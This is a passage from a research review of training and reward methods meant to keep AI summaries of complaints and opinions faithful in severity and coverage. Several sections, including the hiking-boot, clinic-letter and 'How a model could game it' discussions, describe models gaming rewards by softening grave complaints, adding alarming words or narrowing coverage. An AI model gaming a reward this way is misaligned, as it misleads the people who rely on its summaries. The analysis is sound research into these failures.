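| GPT-4, without extra training | 0.175 | 23.1 |
| Written by people | 0.141 | – |

With the polarity reward alone, the model matched the reviews' balance better than people did, but the content of its summaries got worse. The full method also reduced the gap from 0.161 to 0.139 on American political news, where polarity meant liberal or conservative.

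This kind of training can restore an omitted objection. The model's summary of a hiking boot contained only praise before training, but mentioned reports of blisters afterwards.

But the classifier's score measures how likely a sentence is to be negative, not how bad the problem is. "The boots gave me blisters" and "The sole came off on a ridge and I broke my hip" would both score close to 0, so the model could swap one for the other in a summary without losing reward.

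The reward could even favour a softened summary of the clinic letters. Suppose the classifier gives each of the seven approving letters a 1 and each of the three objections a 0, for an average of 0.7. A summary might consist of "Most respondents supported the closure", which scores 1, and "Some raised concerns about access", which scores 0.4 because it is mild. Its average would also be 0.7, matching the average for the letters. If the second sentence reported the brother's death instead, it would score 0, the summary's average would fall to 0.5 and the model would lose reward. The reward for content may not make up the difference.

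### Training on fairer summaries

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* uses preference training to make summaries cover different groups more evenly. It builds its training pairs without asking people for their preferences:

1. The model summarises a set of reviews or tweets, and a program works out which group the summary covers best and which it covers worst.
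2. The program deletes a random 10 per cent of the documents, once from the best-covered group and once from the worst-covered one. The model summarises each reduced set.
3. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the worst becomes the rejected answer.

During training, a pair counts for more if it would help correct a bias that runs through many recent summaries.

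The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on Amazon reviews and two collections of political tweets, using 1,000 sets of documents from each collection. The table shows average scores across the three collections, and lower scores are fairer.

| Model | Equal Coverage before | After | Coverage Parity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
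| Mistral | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

The new method improved Coverage Parity, which measures a consistent lean towards one group, by more than 60 per cent for every model. It improved Equal Coverage, which measures fairness in individual summaries, by 12 to 21 per cent. Ordinary DPO, with pairs chosen from three random summaries, achieved more than half of the Equal Coverage gain. In 30 paired comparisons, people judged the new method's summary fairer 18 times and ordinary DPO's fairer nine times.

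The researchers also tried a method from Lei and colleagues on Llama 3.1, and the model's Equal Coverage score changed only slightly, from 5.14 to 5.07. Rewarding balanced polarity may therefore do little to improve coverage.

The training target is coverage by group, and Equal Coverage still gives a complaint about a slow lift the same weight as one about a dangerous heater. The deletions add another risk. Models often cover negative Amazon reviews better than positive ones, and when they do, the program deletes a negative review at random. If it deletes the review about the heater and the new summary scores better, the model learns to prefer a summary written without the information about the guest's daughter. Exempting the most serious documents from deletion would prevent this, but nobody has tested it.

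### Choosing the best of nine

In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had models summarise what either the left or the right thinks about a topic, using PoliSum, a collection of political opinion articles. They wanted the summaries to include more of that side's key points and fewer unsupported points.

Their simplest method, reranking, involves no training. Llama-3.1-8B writes nine summaries, another model scores each for coverage and faithfulness, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. The researchers then used the same scores to create training pairs, with higher-scoring summaries as the preferred answers, and trained Llama on them with DPO.

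People checked the results by listing the key points in the articles and summaries.

| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.76 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Reranking and training | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Both methods helped, but even the trained model left out more key points than it included. Having several copies of the model debate, or one copy revise its own work, achieved less.

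One of the paper's examples shows why coverage isn't enough to preserve severity. Left-wing writers had called President Biden's response to a Supreme Court abortion ruling a "damning indictment" of his administration's messaging, and one wanted to "dump Biden". A reader had marked three passages as important. The plain summary captured one of them, and the trained model's summary captured all three, which is full coverage by the paper's measure. That summary quoted the word "fumbling", but it left out both of the stronger phrases and described "concerns" about Biden's leadership style.

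Reranking would suit a health board that can't retrain its model, because the board could replace the coverage score with a severity score. But reranking can only choose from summaries the model has already written. If each summary has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the brother's death, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of nine will mention it. If each has a 1 per cent chance, that falls to 9 per cent.

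### Loosening the penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues blame sentiment drift mainly on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, although their own numbers don't support that explanation. Their remedy is to reduce the penalty for emotional words:

penalty = β × Σ wᵢ × KLᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 − γ for an emotional word and 1 for any other

KLᵢ is word i's contribution to the divergence. With γ at 0.3, emotional words get 70 per cent of the usual penalty. The reward and the rest of the training stay the same, so this method needs no new preference pairs.

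| Training | Sentiment variance | Divergence from source | Claimed reduction in drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.210 | 0.082 | – |
| Standard | 0.121 | 0.145 | – |
| Reduced penalty, γ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 18.2 |
| Reduced penalty, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 21.7 |

The claimed reductions of 18 to 22 per cent don't clearly follow from these figures. Standard training lowered the variance by 0.089, and the reduced penalty restored 0.037 or 0.046 of that, which is 42 or 52 per cent. Divergence fell by 23 or 28 per cent. The closest match, 17.6 and 21.9 per cent, comes from dividing the restored variance by the original 0.210.

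In the team's human test on 50 pairs of summaries, reducing the penalty raised the average expressiveness rating from 2.1 to 2.9, compared with 3.4 before reinforcement learning. This seems to have restored some expressiveness, but it is hard to explain why. The penalty keeps the model close to a more expressive reference model, so reducing it should help only if the reward favours emotional words.

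The method targets emotional tone and doesn't compare a summary with its source. It loosens the penalty on "delighted" as well as "appalled", and would do so whether the letter was about a parking space or a death. In an earlier paper, Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that a word-by-word approach misses emotion expressed over a whole phrase. "Fifty minutes after I first rang for an ambulance" is such a phrase, since none of its words is emotional.

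### Using people's own verdicts as the reward

Another option is to reward summaries that the contributors approve of. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Unlike summaries, the "group statements" it writes are meant to win agreement.

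About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many statements, and a personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election that weights every predicted ranking equally. The participants rank the leading statements, criticise the winner and then rank a new set that takes the criticisms into account.

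Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained volunteers rather than professionals. Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues also used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated each side's weight in the statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36.

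That is encouraging for objectors, and it suggests that asking people to criticise a draft is worthwhile. But the line measures only which side a statement is on, so a statement could move towards the minority by giving its view more space in milder words. The researchers had also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiment provides little evidence about furious or bereaved people.

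### Does endorsement favour wording nobody minds?

Suppose the ten people who wrote about the clinic vote on two statements. One mentions "concerns about access", and the other reports that a man died waiting for an ambulance and that his brother expects more deaths. The seven supporters might well choose the milder statement, because the other makes their position look callous. The two people worried about longer journeys might choose it too, because it includes their complaint. The brother would then lose nine to one. He could criticise the winning statement, but any revision that reported the death would have to win another vote.

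*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this pressure from a later platform, a website where AI agents write and rank statements on behalf of their users. The paper compares ten ways of producing a single statement, using opinions from ten of the site's discussions. It concludes that statements most agents recognise as their own tend towards generic language. Statements that name an actor or a deadline are more useful to a policymaker but lose some support.

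The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Two model judges estimated what percentage of agents would prefer each statement to a plain one-step summary, where 50 per cent means no preference. For a statement written with an instruction to be specific, the first judge estimated 26 per cent and the second 87. For the site's own voting method, they estimated 62 and 93 per cent respectively. Only the first judge therefore found that being specific made a statement much less popular, and no human users rated the statements.

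Choosing the most provocative statement also works poorly. When Low and colleagues selected the statement that a model rated most disagreeable, it won only 11 to 13 per cent of the comparisons and was no more specific than most others.

Critics have questioned whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas, the philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after, never thought discussion should aim at consensus. The paper concludes that endorsement is not a sufficient measure, because people also need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), members of the Habermas Machine team accept that the system's opacity could undermine the legitimacy of its statements.

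Zhu and colleagues suggest using DeliberationJudge as a reward model, which would reward summaries based on how it predicts people would rate them. One advantage is its speed. It takes about 0.03 seconds to score a summary against one opinion, or half a minute for 1,000 opinions. Most general-purpose models need more than eight seconds per opinion, or over two hours for 1,000.

But the neutrality rating could reward softening in training, just as it could when ranking models. Suppose a milder summary lowers the brother's representativeness score by 0.4 and raises all ten people's neutrality scores by 0.05. Average representativeness falls by 0.04 and average neutrality rises by 0.05, so the milder summary gets a higher reward. DeliberationJudge may also be better at judging neutrality than representativeness. Its rankings of five models correlated with people's at 0.90 for neutrality and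 0.60 for representativeness, although five models are too few to be sure of the difference.

An organisation could drop the neutrality score and reward the summary on the lowest score from any contributor's perspective, instead of the average. The brother's comment would then have a lot of influence, but so would any eccentric comment. With thousands of contributors, the lowest score would also often be a mistake by DeliberationJudge.

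A reward for coverage does not require a vote. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for covering a reference set of human perspectives and for not repeating itself. The model can earn as much credit for including an unpopular view as a popular one, but it can also earn that credit for a weakened version of the view if the scorer accepts it as a match.

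### Pushing a model towards a sentiment

Steering changes a model's output without retraining it, by adjusting its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* describes how to do this for sentiment. The researchers took 100 pairs of positive and negative texts, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that corresponds to sentiment. They then multiplied this direction by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it wrote a summary.

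Steering worked in all three model families tested. For the small Llama 1B, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering, on a scale from −1 to +1. Steering towards negative sentiment lowered this to −0.30 at strength 1, about the same as asking for a negative summary in the prompt, and to −0.55 at strength 2.

Strong steering reduced quality. Above strength 2, the models began to produce made-up details that fitted the requested sentiment, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Quality fell less in larger models, but in those models prompting worked about as well as steering. The best compromise was to combine a prompt with moderate steering. With Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift.

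Invented facts are an especially serious side effect in complaint summaries, because a summary could include an allegation against a hospital that no patient made. Steering at a fixed strength also pushes every summary in the same direction, so a setting that restored the anger of a furious letter would add anger to the summary of a polite one. Steering could correct a known, uniform loss of tone, but it can't determine how severe each letter is.

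### A reward for severity

The difference in severity between a letter and its summary could also serve as a reward, though this is a proposal, not a tested method. If s is the harm described in the letter and t is the harm described in the summary, both on the 0-to-5 scale for hospital complaints, the reward could be

reward = −[a × max(0, s − t) + b × max(0, t − s)]

The first part penalises understatement and the second penalises overstatement. The table uses a = 2 and b = 1, so the penalty for understatement is twice as large.

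| Letter | Summary | s | t | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brother died waiting for an ambulance | "whose brother died waiting for an ambulance" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The same | "raised concerns about access" | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| The writer bruised a knee on a loose step | "bruised a knee on a loose step" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same | "suffered serious injuries in a fall" | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Omitting a grave letter would count as t = 0, but omitting a mild one should carry no penalty, because a summary of thousands of letters can't mention them all. The reward should also average the scores for grave and mild letters separately, or the mild ones would outweigh the few that matter most.

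Penalising understatement much more heavily than overstatement would teach the model to settle doubts in favour of the worst reading. Consider the calm letter from the writer whose mother died fifty minutes after the first call for an ambulance. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the delay having caused the death (5) and having done only minimal harm (1). If understatement counts double, claiming the worst incurs a penalty of 4 half the time, an average of 2, while assuming the best incurs a penalty of 8 half the time, an average of 4. The model would learn to write that the delay killed her, which the writer never claims. The better summary is that she died fifty minutes after the first call, so the scorer has to accept an accurate report of an ambiguous event.

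Preference training could use the same idea. For each letter, people would write or approve three summaries of equal length, one accurate, one softened and one exaggerated. The accurate summary would be paired with each of the other two and marked as preferred. The letters should include calm accounts of deaths and angry complaints about parking, so that the model can't succeed by copying the writer's tone.

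### How a model could game it

The easiest way for a model to game the scorer would be to add alarming words. If the scorer rewards "devastating" or "life-threatening", the model will learn to use them regardless of what happened. It could also write that respondents "described extremely serious harm", which sounds grave but leaves the board not knowing what the harm was. A good scorer would therefore record what happened and to whom before giving a number, and give no credit for adjectives.

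Adding an entailment check would also help, because it would catch many of the exaggerations that the severity scorer missed. The severity reward would in turn discourage the vague wording that an entailment check allows.

A model might also report the death and neglect everything else. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained to summarize information about a person from several sources. One version of the reward depended on how confidently another model could predict the person's actions from the summary. With that reward, the model wrote mostly about past activities, which were the strongest clues, and used little from the other sources. A severity reward would need to be paired with a separate reward for coverage, just as Lei and colleagues needed one for content.

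The scorer is probably the greatest weakness, because training can only be as good as the scores, and the older models in the Singapore study scored severity poorly. That study contained too few grave complaints to train a better scorer. A training set would have to come from organisations that receive many grave complaints, and trained people would have to score them.

Researchers should also test the trained model with a different scorer from the one used to train it. Feng and Jiang (2025), in *SUMFORU*, trained a small model to write review summaries for particular kinds of shopper, with a large Qwen model supplying the reward. The Qwen model's scores for fit to the shopper rose from 0.55 to 0.89 during reinforcement learning, while its scores for grounding in the reviews fell from 0.53 to 0.43. When a model from another developer scored the summaries, fit rose much less, from 0.45 to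 0.62, and grounding improved. Three people who compared summaries for ten cases preferred the trained model's, so the gain was real, but the two scorers disagreed on whether the summaries had become less accurate.

Reranking is an easy way to find such problems before anyone trains a model. Researchers could have an ordinary model write nine summaries of each of a few hundred complaints, then ask people to compare the summary the severity scorer ranks highest with another picked at random. If the top-ranked summaries were more alarming but no more accurate, training on the scores would probably make the model worse.
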